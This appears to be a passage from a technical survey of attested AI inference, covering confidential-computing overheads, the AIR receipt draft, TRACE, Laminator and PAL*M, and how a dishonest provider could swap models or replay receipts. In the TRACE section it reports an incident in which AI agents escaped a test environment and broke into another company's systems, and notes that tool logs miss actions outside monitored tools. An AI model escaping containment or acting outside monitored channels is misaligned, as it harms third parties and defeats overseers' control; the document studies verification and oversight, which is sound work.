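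Repeating the check with a new nonce produces a fresh signature over the old register values, unless software has extended them. A second check could reveal that the operator had restarted the VM with different firmware, but not that someone had replaced the weights in memory.

People with legitimate access can cause this problem as easily as attackers can. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that many confidential VMs run under Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers. A Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a VM that has passed attestation and act there with full privileges without changing any of the boot measurements.

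EnclaveX therefore adds a second check inside the VM. A kernel module, which the boot process measures, hashes the AI application while it runs and signs the result. A separate attested service gives the application its decryption keys only if that hash is on an approved list. The module also turns off the VM's memory-dumping features so an administrator cannot copy the keys out of memory. Schambach and colleagues found no measurable slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential VM. The hash covers the application, but the weights are covered only if the module or the application hashes them too.

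MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public comment, makes the same distinction more generally. It treats the identity of a software image and the behaviour of the running system as separate layers, each with its own evidence.

An attacker may also be able to interfere with the connection between the processor and the GPU after start-up. Gu and colleagues intercepted traffic on this connection in a server with H100 GPUs, from the Hopper generation. The driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor, but much of the accompanying bookkeeping data was unencrypted. An attacker who controls the host could change that data to reorder, repeat or drop commands, and the researchers conclude that this may partly undermine the integrity of execution. They could not assess the path that carries operations from CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general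 computing on GPUs, because the code is closed. AI models depend heavily on that path, so the computation claim remains significantly uncertain. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA.

All these protections also assume that nobody attacks the machine physically. Asad and colleagues state this assumption and list whoever houses the hardware among the parties the customer must trust.

### What protection costs

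*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the most detailed figures for current hardware. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. They ran each workload twice on a single server with eight B200s, once with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode on and once with both off. They kept the disks, models and GPUs the same, and rebooted between runs because leftover state had distorted an early test.

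The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, handling 32 requests at a time. Each request had 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. Protection reduced throughput by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, based on medians of five runs. The loss depended heavily on the length of the answer, and reached 14% in a single run with 256 tokens of output. GPUs that share a model exchange a lot of encrypted data while they process the prompt, and this exchange takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

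The choice of software made a bigger difference. On one GPU, the standard release of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, lost 34% to 39% of its throughput in confidential mode with the small model Qwen3-8B. Normally the GPU starts the next step while the last token is still being copied to the processor, but in confidential mode it had to wait for the copy. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker and made some related changes, the loss with a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, was at most 0.6% in one series of tests and at most 6.5% in another. These fixes were not yet standard in the released software, so a company that only switches on confidential mode may well see the larger loss of the standard release.

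Training was more expensive, at 10% to 13% in most setups and 24% in one that used 8-bit numbers.

NVIDIA's own figures, from July 2026, are similar. The company tested Qwen3.5-397B on its newer HGX B300 system with TDX, using 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Throughput was 2.0% to 7.5% lower with inputs of 1,024 tokens, and 1.0% to 3.6% lower with inputs of 8,192. NVIDIA sells the hardware and advertises performance of "up to 98%" of the unprotected level, which omits the less favourable results in its table. Its test also used patched software.

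Schambach and colleagues got much worse results on an H200, a Hopper GPU. With Llama 3.1 8B and 128 tokens each of input and output, throughput fell by 63% when the GPU handled one request at a time and by 35% when it handled 64. This fits Asad and Grunseid's explanation, since they found that each piece of work sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. A fixed delay like this reduces throughput most when the model is small and the pieces of work are short. The two tests used different GPUs and software, though, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributed.

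These figures cover the overhead of running a model in protected hardware, but not of identifying the model. Hashing the weights and signing answers would add to it. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or the VM's start-up time, and NVIDIA measured only steady operation. Loading is also slower. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted copies to a GPU at between 3.5 and about 10 gigabytes per second, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 without encryption. This matters little for a model that stays loaded for weeks, but it would matter to a provider that often switches models.

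### Models too large for one server

NVIDIA supports confidential computing across up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs, with encryption on NVLink, the fast connection between them. Asad and Grunseid give the usable memory of a B200 as 183 gigabytes, so eight have about 1.46 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters needs one terabyte at 8 bits per parameter, so it fits on eight B200s with some room left for the data of ongoing conversations. At 16 bits it needs two terabytes and has to be split across servers.

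Splitting a model across servers is harder in confidential mode. Large installations normally let a network card read and write GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this. Data sent between servers has to leave the GPU through the slow encrypted path, pass through both processors, and enter the other GPU the same way. This slower route also affects models that would fit on one server, because providers often process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another. Asad and Grunseid did not measure either arrangement, so the low single-digit losses apply only within a single server. Each additional server also needs its own attestation, and the customer needs some assurance that all the attested servers, and no others, took part in an answer.

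In their draft format for joint results, Kostal and colleagues assume that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, but a model spread over eight GPUs in a single server has to share it. A result in this format would therefore rest on an assumption that doesn't hold for the setup Asad and Grunseid tested. The draft's expiry date was 22 November 2026.

A newer standard called TDISP may remove the network bottleneck. It lets a confidential VM accept a GPU or network card into its protected area, so the GPU and network card could exchange data without going through the processors. Both devices and their drivers must support TDISP, and the server that Asad and Grunseid tested did not.

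## Signed receipts for single answers: the AIR format

A hardware report describes how a machine started, often long before it answered a given question. To connect the report to one answer, the serving program has to write and sign another record. Tsyrulnikov's Attested Inference Receipt (AIR) is a proposed format for that record. Each receipt covers one request, one model and one response.

AIR is an individual Internet-Draft, so like Sharif's draft, it is not a standard. Its intended status is "Informational", so it would not become one even if the IETF published it. Tsyrulnikov, of the company Cyntrisec, posted version 00 on 1 March 2026 and version 01 on 12 March. The current version, 02, followed on 5 July and expires on 6 January 2027.

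### One receipt, field by field

A receipt is a small binary file with sixteen required fields, up to two optional ones, and a signature that covers them all. Checkers must reject any receipt with a field they don't recognise. Tsyrulnikov's worked example is a receipt for MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model, running in an AWS Nitro Enclave, which is an isolated virtual machine on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's Nitro Security Module signs the enclave's attestation reports. AIR also supports Intel TDX.

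| Field | Contents | What a checker can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | SHA-256 hash of the model's files | A published hash of the named model |
| Request hash | Hash of the request | The request the customer sent |
| Response hash | Hash of the answer | The answer the customer received |
| Nonce (optional) | A random number from the checker | The number the checker sent |
| Attestation document hash | Hash of the hardware report | The report itself |
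| Platform measurements | Copies of the hardware's registers | The registers in the report |
| Issuer, model name, model version, policy version | Text the operator chose | Nothing independent |
| Receipt ID, time, sequence number | Values the serving program wrote | Nothing independent |
| Running time, peak memory | Values the serving program wrote | Nothing independent |
| Security mode | "production" or "evaluation" | Nothing independent |
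| Hashing method (optional) | How the program computed the model hash | Nothing independent |
| Format identifier | A fixed web address | The same fixed address |

AIR permits three ways to compute the model hash. The program can hash a single weight file, join several weight files in order of filename and hash the result, or hash a list of each file's hash. The list can also cover configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If it included the template around a user's prompt, the template attack described earlier would be detectable, which it isn't from a hash of the weights alone.

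Even one extra space in the hashed text changes the request and response hashes. In version 01, Tsyrulnikov specified hashing the raw bytes that the program received and sent. Version 02 lets the serving program choose what to hash, so customers need to find out what it chose before they can repeat the calculation. Hashing also hides short texts poorly, because anyone who sees a receipt for a yes-or-no question can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing would prevent this, but then only people who know the secret could check the hash.

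On Nitro, the required measurement registers cover the system image, the kernel and the application. On TDX, the required registers are MRTD, RTMR0 and RTMR1, which on Google's cloud cover nothing past the boot loader. RTMR2 and RTMR3 are optional, and AIR versions 00 and 01 had no fields for them. The serving program selects which optional registers to include, so Tsyrulnikov requires checkers to reject a receipt that omits a register they need to identify that program.

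### What the checker can test

Tsyrulnikov sorts the eighteen fields into three classes by what could confirm them. Twelve are self-asserted. The signature shows that the program wrote them, but nothing shows that they are true. Four (the model hash, the request and response hashes, and the nonce) are "externally corroborable" by someone who already has the matching item. The last two, the platform measurements and the hash of the attestation document, become meaningful once the checker has obtained and verified the hardware report.

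The example receipt illustrates the first class. It passes every check in the draft even though it gives the model's peak memory use as 0 megabytes, which is impossible for a running program. The example is only test data, but a false figure in a real receipt would also pass.

In version 00, Tsyrulnikov's example receipt had the value "FullAttestation" in its security mode field, written by the same program whose attestation was in question. Version 02 allows only "production" and "evaluation", and forbids checkers from counting "production" in a receipt's favour. The field now only lets an honest test system mark its receipts so that nobody relies on them. The IETF working group had already removed a similar field from the underlying token standard, because a device's statement about its own security level proves nothing.

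The platform measurements in the receipt are only the serving program's copies of values from a hardware report, so the checker has to compare each one with the original, byte for byte.

The label "externally corroborable" overstates what a customer can check with the model hash. A customer who hashes their own request and gets the value in the receipt has confirmed that the receipt is about that request, but comparing the model hash with a published one confirms only that the receipt names the right model. The dishonest provider who served model B under model A's hash would pass this comparison. Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that the hash does not by itself prove that anyone loaded or ran the model files. To establish that, the checker has to know which program wrote the hash and what that program does, and can identify the program only through the key that signed the receipt.

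### Binding the key to the hardware report

Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a well-formed receipt with it. The checker therefore needs evidence that the private key belongs to a particular program inside a TEE. On TDX the procedure runs as follows:

1. The serving program starts inside the TEE and generates a key pair there. The private key stays in protected memory.
2. The program computes a hash that includes the public key and asks the hardware for a report with this hash in the free 64-byte field.
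3. The hardware adds its measurements, and Intel's quoting software signs the whole, producing a quote.
4. When the program answers a request, it writes a receipt, includes the hash of the quote, and signs the receipt with the private key.
5. The checker obtains the quote, follows its signature up to Intel's root key, and compares the measurements with reference values for the audited serving program.
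6. The checker recomputes the hash from step 2 with the public key that verified the receipt, and confirms that it equals the contents of the free field.
7. The checker confirms that the receipt's document hash and measurements match the quote.

The hash in step 2 covers several items at once:

free field = SHA-512(label, platform, version, *C*, *K*, *n*, *e*)

*K* is the public key for receipts, *C* is the public key for the encrypted connection, *n* is a nonce for the session, and *e* is an optional hash of further platform evidence. The label stops anyone from passing off a hash made for another purpose as one of these. A length precedes each item whose size could be ambiguous, so nobody can move bytes from the end of one item to the start of the next and get the same hash. SHA-512 produces 64 bytes, which fills the field. Nitro reports have more room, so the program can put *K* itself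 in the report.

Tsyrulnikov also requires that the program use this key only for receipts. If the program used the same key to sign login tokens, for example, an attacker might get it to sign some bytes for a login and then present them as a receipt.

The requirements have become stricter. Version 00 only recommended putting the key in the hardware report. Version 02 requires this whenever someone offers a receipt as evidence that a TEE produced an answer. It also requires a checker to state whether it verified the receipt alone or the hardware evidence too.

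### An impostor with a genuine quote

Suppose a checker does everything except step 6. The dishonest provider runs the approved program with model A once on a real TDX machine and saves the quote. It then sets up an ordinary server with the cheaper model B and generates a key pair there.

A customer sends a request with a nonce, and B answers. The server writes a receipt containing A's hash, the customer's nonce and the correct hashes of the request and response. It copies the measurements from the saved quote, adds the quote's hash, and signs the receipt with the ordinary key. The provider publishes the matching public key on its website.

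Tsyrulnikov describes a substitution or relay attack, in which someone presents one program's receipt with another program's hardware evidence. The receipt's signature is valid, the quote is genuine, its measurements match the audited program, and every hash agrees with the thing it describes, yet no TEE was involved in producing the answer. The provider doesn't even need a TDX machine, because it can copy a quote from somebody else's honest server.

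Step 6 exposes the fraud, because the free field in the saved quote contains a hash of a different key. The provider could run a modified program in a TEE and have it put a hash of the ordinary key in the field. The checker would detect this as long as it compares the registers that cover the program, because the program's measurements would not match the reference values.

Tsyrulnikov describes a second version in which the attacker breaks into the serving program, copies out its private key, and pairs it with a new hardware report. The check catches this too, because the new report doesn't contain that key. But the attacker could more easily keep using the original report, which does contain the stolen key. Receipts signed with that key on any computer would then pass all seven steps. Key binding therefore stops only impostors who don't have the private key, and it cannot help once the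 key has left the TEE.

### Old receipts and missing ones

A genuine receipt can also mislead if someone reuses it. A reseller might store the answer and receipt for a common question, then give both to the next customer who sends the same request. The hashes match and the signature is valid, but no model ran for the second customer.

The best defence is a nonce that the customer chooses and the program must copy into the receipt. A checker can instead record the ID of every receipt and reject repeats, but that wouldn't work in this example because the second customer has never seen the first customer's receipt. Tsyrulnikov requires at least one of the two defences before a checker concludes that a TEE produced the answer. Without either, the checker has only the receipt's timestamp, which depends on the server's clock. A Nitro Enclave has no independent clock and takes the time from its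 host machine.

On TDX, requiring a new nonce for every request can add overhead because each request then needs a new quote. The hash in the quote's free field includes a session nonce, and any nonce in the receipt must match it. The customer can instead keep one nonce for a whole session and detect repeats within it by receipt ID. Fresh quotes also limit how long a stolen signing key works, since a thief who has lost access to the machine cannot obtain a quote with the new nonce.

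A nonce proves freshness only to the person who chose it, so it does little for an auditor who arrives a year later. The auditor also can't tell whether the provider has handed over every receipt. Receipts have sequence numbers, but these restart whenever the program does, and a compromised program can write any numbers. Tsyrulnikov suggests submitting receipts to a public append-only log, which would give each one an independent time and position but would not reveal receipts that the provider never submitted. A provider could also serve B to some customers without issuing receipts and show the auditor a perfect archive for the rest, so customers need to insist on a receipt for every answer.

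### What a valid receipt leaves open

A verifier who has completed the checks so far knows that an audited program in a TEE signed the receipt. Tsyrulnikov describes the receipt as evidence that the verifier still has to judge. For production use, the verifier must reject machines that have out-of-date firmware or run in debug mode, which lets the operator look inside the TEE.

As in Sharif's scheme, the model hash supports the loading claim only if the program hashes the weights it loads rather than copying a hash from a settings file. AIR has no field that distinguishes the two cases, so someone has to read the code to check.

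The running model can also differ from the files. Tsyrulnikov gives several examples, including speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check, and rounding the weights to fewer bits after loading. A provider could hash the full-precision files, round the weights in memory, and issue receipts with the full-precision hash. Many customers would call that model substitution. As before, whether a provider can do this depends on what the audited program allows.

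AIR doesn't record sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each token is. Tsyrulnikov considers adding these settings in a later version, but warns that a checker generally couldn't confirm them, because GPU inference doesn't produce identical bits on every run. A later version might also hash the user's message, the operator's instructions and any retrieved documents separately. At present, a single request hash covers them all.

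GPUs are a larger omission. The KNOX design includes a GPU attestation in the data it signs, but an AIR receipt covers only the processor's TEE, even on a server whose GPUs are in confidential mode. Tsyrulnikov forbids anyone from presenting a receipt as evidence that the GPUs are in that mode. Large models do nearly all of their arithmetic on GPUs, so much of the computation claim falls outside the receipt. A customer of such a model therefore has to verify the GPU report separately and then work out whether those GPUs belong to the machine that signed the receipt.

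If a flaw in the TEE exposes the attestation key or gives the operator access to protected memory, Tsyrulnikov regards all of AIR's guarantees about the TEE as void. The format has no way to revoke receipts from a compromised machine, so checkers have to follow the chip makers' security notices. Even with sound hardware and an honest program, the hardware report usually dates from start-up. The receipt then shows that an attested program signed for the answer, but does not independently show when the program produced it.

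### Size, speed and platforms

Only version 00 has speed measurements. In it, Tsyrulnikov reports a 599-byte sample receipt and a median signing time of about 32 microseconds on an Amazon cloud server. For a 1-kilobyte request and a 4-kilobyte response, the estimated cryptographic time per receipt was about 37 microseconds. On a Google cloud server it was 62 microseconds, which Tsyrulnikov attributes to an older version of the cryptographic library and a different processor generation. Version 01 dropped these figures, and version 02 gives only a typical receipt size of under 1 kilobyte.

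The 37 microseconds is a sum of separate benchmarks, in microseconds:

0.931 (request) + 3.227 (response) + 0.931 (attestation document) + 31.763 (signature) = 36.852

Tsyrulnikov ran these benchmarks on a machine for compiling software, so they don't show how fast the same steps run inside a TEE. They also leave out hashing the model, which the program can do once at start-up, and obtaining hardware reports, which could add a lot of time if a customer wants a new one for every request. Still, a large model usually takes seconds to write a long answer, so the customer would barely notice if signing were a thousand times slower than in these benchmarks.

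Cyntrisec tested its software on three platforms in late February 2026: Nitro Enclaves, TDX on Google's Confidential Space service, and the same service with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. All three versions of the draft list these tests as passed, but Tsyrulnikov changed the description of the software from "Deployment-validated" in version 00 to the more modest "Demonstration" in version 02.

The stricter rules on key binding explain at least part of the difference. On Nitro, the software completes the chain from the receipt to the hardware report. On Google's platforms, the receipt contains the hash of a report from start-up, while a separate report contains the signing key. Version 02 requires one report to do both, so Tsyrulnikov treats the Google receipts as signed logs that don't establish that a TEE was involved. Fixing this is future work.

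Cyntrisec tested the one complete chain on an Amazon m6i server, which has no GPU, so it hasn't shown that the chain works for a large model. Amazon also both operates the machine and endorses its reports. That may satisfy a customer who wants protection from a model provider that rents Amazon's servers, but it offers much less to one who distrusts Amazon.

### Neighbouring drafts

Several other Internet-Drafts define similar records. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a compact text format that ties an outcome to a request hash under a published key. The format is meant to be simple enough for many people to write their own checkers. In a later version, a receipt can include the public key, but Chueayen points out that this shows only that nobody has altered the receipt. To learn who issued it, the checker must get the key from somewhere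 else. AIR solves this problem by getting the key from the hardware report.

*Verifiable ACRs* (2026) covers whole conversations with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling other software. It combines remote attestation with public logs so that an auditor can examine a conversation later and the parties cannot easily deny it. Tsyrulnikov also mentions a draft for describing an agent's identity, training and data-handling rules, and suggests that AIR could provide the per-answer receipt in Sharif's longer chain.

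These formats overlap, but a checker written for one generally cannot read another. AIR uses a binary encoding and field numbers from a range reserved for private use, while Chueayen uses text. Tsyrulnikov hopes to align AIR's field numbers with other drafts once those drafts are stable.

### TRACE: a record of policies and tools

A receipt for one answer records little of what an agent does when it reads files, makes payments and calls other programs to complete a task. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a broader record for such agents. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, introduced it in June 2026. On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed the specification to the foundation, and named AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as partners in the work. According to OPAQUE (2026), the software library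 had been downloaded more than 135,000 times in ten weeks, though a download count doesn't show how many organisations issue or check these records.

The arrangements for developing TRACE are less clear. OPAQUE's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation later removed the coalition from their statements, according to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026).

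The project page for *TRACE v0.1* (2026), a developer preview, gives a sample record for a payments agent. Like an AIR receipt, it has a model name, a hash of the weights and a hardware measurement. It adds:

- the agent's identity
- a public key
- a hash of the policy the agent had to follow, and whether the software enforced it
- a label for the sensitivity of the data
- a hash of the log of tool calls, and the number of calls
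- details of how the developers built the software
- a verifier's verdict on the evidence
- a link to an entry in a public log

A bank investigating an unexpected payment could use this to learn which version of its rules was in force and confirm that nobody had since edited the log of tool calls. Because the record includes a verifier's verdict, a customer who trusts the verifier doesn't have to appraise the hardware evidence alone. TRACE also lists NVIDIA's H100 as a supported platform.

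Unlike AIR, the sample record contains no nonce and no hash of the user's request or the final answer. On its own, it could support a statement that an agent ran under certain rules, but it could not tie a model to a particular output.

Not every field can be independently verified, although the project page says each one can. The sample record labels its data "confidential", but an outsider cannot tell from the record whether that label is correct. A policy hash identifies the rules, but the statement that the software enforced them comes from the software itself. As with AIR, the hardware measurement helps only if it covers the program that wrote these fields and somebody has audited that program. TRACE therefore requires a broader audit than AIR, covering the code that applies the policy, labels the data and logs the tools as well as the code that hashes the model.

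The weights hash is also a problem. The sample names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the hardware measurement comes from a machine with an AMD processor. If the payments agent reaches Claude through an API, as most of Anthropic's customers do, that machine never holds the weights and cannot hash them. The agent's software would have to copy the hash from Anthropic or leave it out, and a measurement of the agent's machine would not cover the server that ran Claude. OPAQUE's announcement is more plausible for open-weight models, which a company can run and measure on its own protected hardware.

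Tool logs have a different gap, which is that they can miss actions an agent takes without calling a monitored tool. The project's reference software enforces policy and collects evidence only when an agent calls a tool. The log's hash makes later edits detectable, but actions taken another way never enter the log or the count. Aaron Fulkerson, OPAQUE's chief executive, says that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". In support of TRACE, OPAQUE cites the recent incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An accurate record could have shown which restrictions were in force when that test began. It would probably have missed much of what the agents did after they got out, unless they kept using the monitored tools.

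## Measuring the model inside protected hardware: Laminator and PAL*M

The model hash in an AIR receipt is only as reliable as the program that wrote it. Since 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Aalto University and elsewhere have been building measured programs inside the TEE that load the weights, hash them, run the model and have the hardware sign the result. A customer who trusts the program and the chip then has good reason to believe the loading and computation claims, even without trusting the provider.

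### Laminator

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) aims to improve model cards, the short documents in which companies describe a model's training data, intended use and test scores. The provider writes the card, so readers have to take it on trust. Laminator produces cards whose entries readers can check, including a new kind called the inference card, which covers a single answer.

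Laminator runs on Intel's SGX, the TEE for single programs. Inside the protected area, or enclave, a Python script called the measurer carries out a task and records its inputs and outputs. SGX hashes the enclave's initial contents into a value called MRENCLAVE. Software called Gramine ensures that this value covers the measurer, the PyTorch machine-learning library and the other program files the enclave uses.

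Models and datasets differ from task to task, so Laminator hashes them separately. It hashes each file while reading it into the enclave and uses that copy from then on. If it hashed the file on disk and read it again later, the operator could swap the file in between.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, a poster that preceded Laminator, grouped the attestations by how often a provider has to make them:

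| Attestation | What the signature ties together | Made once per |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Training set and a statistic about it, such as the ratio of men to women | Dataset |
| Training | Model, architecture, training set and training settings | Model |
| Accuracy | Model, test set and score | Model |
| Fairness | Model, test set and a measure of unequal treatment | Model |
| Robustness | Model, test set of deliberately misleading inputs and score | Model |
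| Input-model-output | Model, input and output | Answer |

The last of these is the inference receipt in its simplest form:

Sign("IOAtt", H(*M*), H(*I*), H(*O*))

*M* is the model, *I* is the input, *O* is the output and "IOAtt" is a label for the type of record. The enclave signs only after it has run *M* on *I* to compute *O*.

Each record contains the model's hash, so a checker can combine them. One of Laminator's test models judges whether a film review is positive, and got 85.6% of its test reviews right. A customer could confirm that a particular verdict came from this model, that the model achieved that score on a certain test set, and that it was trained on a certain dataset. In Sharif's chain of signatures, the customer had only the provider's word that the model came from the listed data. Here the enclave does the training, so the customer has evidence of this too. A trusted party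 still has to certify that the test set is fair, since a provider could choose easy examples.

Duddu and colleagues tested six small models, two each for census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. The largest had 14.7 million parameters and took up 59 megabytes. Attestation added at most 0.32% to training time and 0.35% to the time for measuring accuracy. But training was slow on an ordinary processor. The larger film review model, with only 2 million parameters, took 59 hours.

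Attestation added proportionally much more time to single answers. The smallest model took 0.75 milliseconds to load and answer, and attestation added almost 30 more, nearly all of it for the hardware's signature. The researchers solved this by signing answers with a key that the hardware had attested once, as AIR later did. This cut the added time to 0.88 milliseconds. (Their table gives the remaining overhead across the six models as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times in the same table work out at 17% to 117%.) For most of the models, hashing the model again for every answer accounted for the largest share of the remaining added time.

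### PAL\*M and language models

A large language model needs a GPU to run at a reasonable speed, and its training data may not fit in protected memory. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends Laminator's approach to handle both problems. The two papers share three authors. PAL\*M runs in a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode.

Somebody who wants an attestation sends a request naming an operation, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) or answering a question. The rest goes as follows:

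1. The host, which the design doesn't trust, saves the request and its inputs to disk.
2. PAL\*M's code inside the VM reads the inputs into protected memory and hashes what it has read.
3. The code runs the operation on the processor and GPU, then hashes the output.
4. It puts the operation's name, the requester's challenge and the hashes in the free field of a hardware report. (To fit them in, the code has to hash these items together.)
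5. Intel's quoting software signs the report and produces a quote.

Unlike an AIR receipt, the record also includes the GPU's own attestation, so a checker can tell if the operator gave the VM an unprotected GPU. PAL\*M relies on the encrypted session between the VM and the GPU to ensure that the attested GPU is the one in use, so it inherits any weakness in that connection, including the unprotected command data that Gu and colleagues found.

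The requester can pass the quote to a regulator or customer later, and any number of people can check it. This also lets a provider cheat by asking the model the same question twenty times and handing over only the most flattering answer, with a valid quote. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that checkers publish nonces that expire, or ask for attestations of whole conversations.

### Hashing data that arrives in random order

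Training programs usually read records from disk as they need them, in random order. The host controls the disk and could change a record after the dataset is hashed, so that hash wouldn't show what the model was trained on. PAL\*M's code therefore has to hash each record as it arrives. An ordinary running hash would depend on the order of the records, so a checker couldn't compare it with a published value.

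PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. It turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime. For records *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, the result is

MSH = H(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × H(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × H(*d*ₙ ‖ *n*)

Each factor includes the record's position in the dataset. If the code requests record 3 and the host supplies record 2, the product contains H(*d*₂ ‖ 3), which isn't a factor of the correct product. Without the positions, the host could reorder the data without changing the product, and the order of training data can affect how a model behaves.

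The method works only when the program reads every record exactly once. For partial reads, PAL\*M suggests a Merkle tree. Publishers normally provide an ordinary hash of a dataset, so PAL\*M has a separate operation that reads the data, computes both hashes and signs them as a pair.

Hashing took about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, whatever the operation. This is small compared with fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, which took 311 milliseconds per record, but large compared with computing a simple statistic, which took under 4 milliseconds. In one test, a version based on elliptic curves cut the measurement time by 47%.

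### What PAL\*M attests, and at what cost

PAL\*M covers data preparation, dataset statistics, training, fine-tuning, quantization, evaluation and inference. The quantization record links the hashes of the original and quantized models, as in *Attestable Audits*. An evaluation record contains the score and the hashes of the model, its tokenizer and the test set.

For a single answer, the record contains hashes of the question, the model, the tokenizer and the response, along with the GPU's attestation. Like AIR, it leaves out sampling settings such as temperature, so it can show that the model gave this answer, but not that the model would usually give it. For a conversation, PAL\*M adds a hash of the history, because earlier messages influence later answers.

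The table below shows some of the main results, averaged over five runs on a machine with one 94-gigabyte H100. The times without PAL\*M also come from a TDX machine, so the increase excludes the ordinary slowdown from confidential computing. In the first four rows, the dataset stayed on disk.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing a statistic for the BookCorpus dataset | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
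| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| One question to Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| 50 questions to Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report smaller percentages because they divide the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M rather than by the original time. By their method, the single question has an overhead of 66%, although it took three times as long. Their abstract gives an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, but two of their results are slightly higher (11.2% for the exam and 11.4% for the 50 questions).

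When the dataset fitted in protected memory, the code could hash it once on loading. The increase for training and fine-tuning was then 0.2% or less.

Hashing the model's 15 gigabytes of weights took 27 seconds, which was almost all the extra time for a single question. At that speed, hashing a one-terabyte model would take about half an hour. A provider could accept this delay at start-up, but not for every question.

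*Beyond Training*, which cites PAL\*M, estimates that providers could meet a legal requirement for attested inference within two to three years by adapting existing hardware services. The experiments support this estimate for models that fit on one GPU, but provide much less evidence for the largest models, which run on many GPUs.

### Two signatures for one answer

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, published in September 2026, avoids the repeated hashing. Its system is for people who want a model to work on their private data without revealing it to each other. At start-up, the code hashes the weights and signs

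σ_M = Sign(H(*w*), *n*)

For each answer, it then signs

σ_out = Sign(H(*π*, σ_in, σ_M, *y*), *n*)

The terms are:

- *w* is the model's weights, including any adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves).
- *n* is a nonce from the checker.
- *π* is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. If it is private, its hash takes its place.
- σ_in is a signature over the hash of the user's input, made in the same way as σ_M.
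- *y* is the output.
- Sign uses a private key that never leaves the TEE.

The first signature is evidence that the TEE had loaded weights *w*, and the second is evidence that those weights produced *y* from that input and system prompt. The second contains the first, so nobody can replace the model's record without invalidating the signature on the answer. Including the operator's system prompt *π* is useful because changing it can alter answers a great deal even when the weights stay the same.

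Hashing took 58 to 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a test with questions about private documents, attesting each batch of answers in hardware then added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time, and signing with an attested key added at most 0.005%. These percentages are low partly because the running time includes a slow privacy check.

That check can also change which model wrote the text the user receives. A second model, Qwen3-8B, reads each answer and rewrites it if it reveals private information. The system signs the check and the rewriting separately, so a customer needs all the signatures to know where the final wording came from.

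### From a sound chip to a true statement

*Beyond Training* describes attested inference as proof of the hardware's initial state, the code it runs and the integrity of the computation. The hardware measures only the code. Whether the computation was right depends on what that code does, so getting from a genuine quote to "this model produced this output" takes several assumptions:

1. The chips isolate protected memory, measure software accurately and keep their signing keys secret.
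2. The measurements in the quote cover all the code that can affect the answer.
3. That code does what its auditors think it does.
4. It hashes everything it runs as part of the model, and runs the same bytes that it hashed.
5. The weights and code stay unchanged from then until the answer is complete.
6. The answer comes from those weights, on this machine and its attested GPU.
7. Only this code can use the signing key.
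8. The checker's own software is correct and has the right reference values.

The file claim needs a further assumption, that the published hash really belongs to the named model.

Much of the criticism of TEEs concerns the chips. Song objects that attestation moves the customer's trust to the chip vendor's root keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through signals such as timing and power use). Laminator and PAL\*M both leave side-channel attacks to other work, and PAL\*M also excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the wires to the memory.

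Measuring all the relevant code is a bigger problem for virtual machines than for SGX. Laminator's MRENCLAVE covers the measurer and its libraries. PAL*M represents the VM's image with a single hash, but TDX's default boot measurements may not cover the Python scripts and libraries, so a deployment has to add them. Otherwise a provider could alter the scripts without changing any value that the customer checks.

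Xie and colleagues count the verifier as part of the code that must be correct, because it will accept a bad quote if it skips a comparison.

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways an attacker could defeat a protocol. Under their assumptions, they proved that an attacker who controls the host and the network cannot forge a quote that passes verification. The proof assumes that the chip, Intel's quoting software and PAL\*M's own VM are trustworthy, and it models the AI operation as an abstract function that always gives the right result. It is good evidence that the protocol's message exchange is secure, but it doesn't cover bugs in the Python code.

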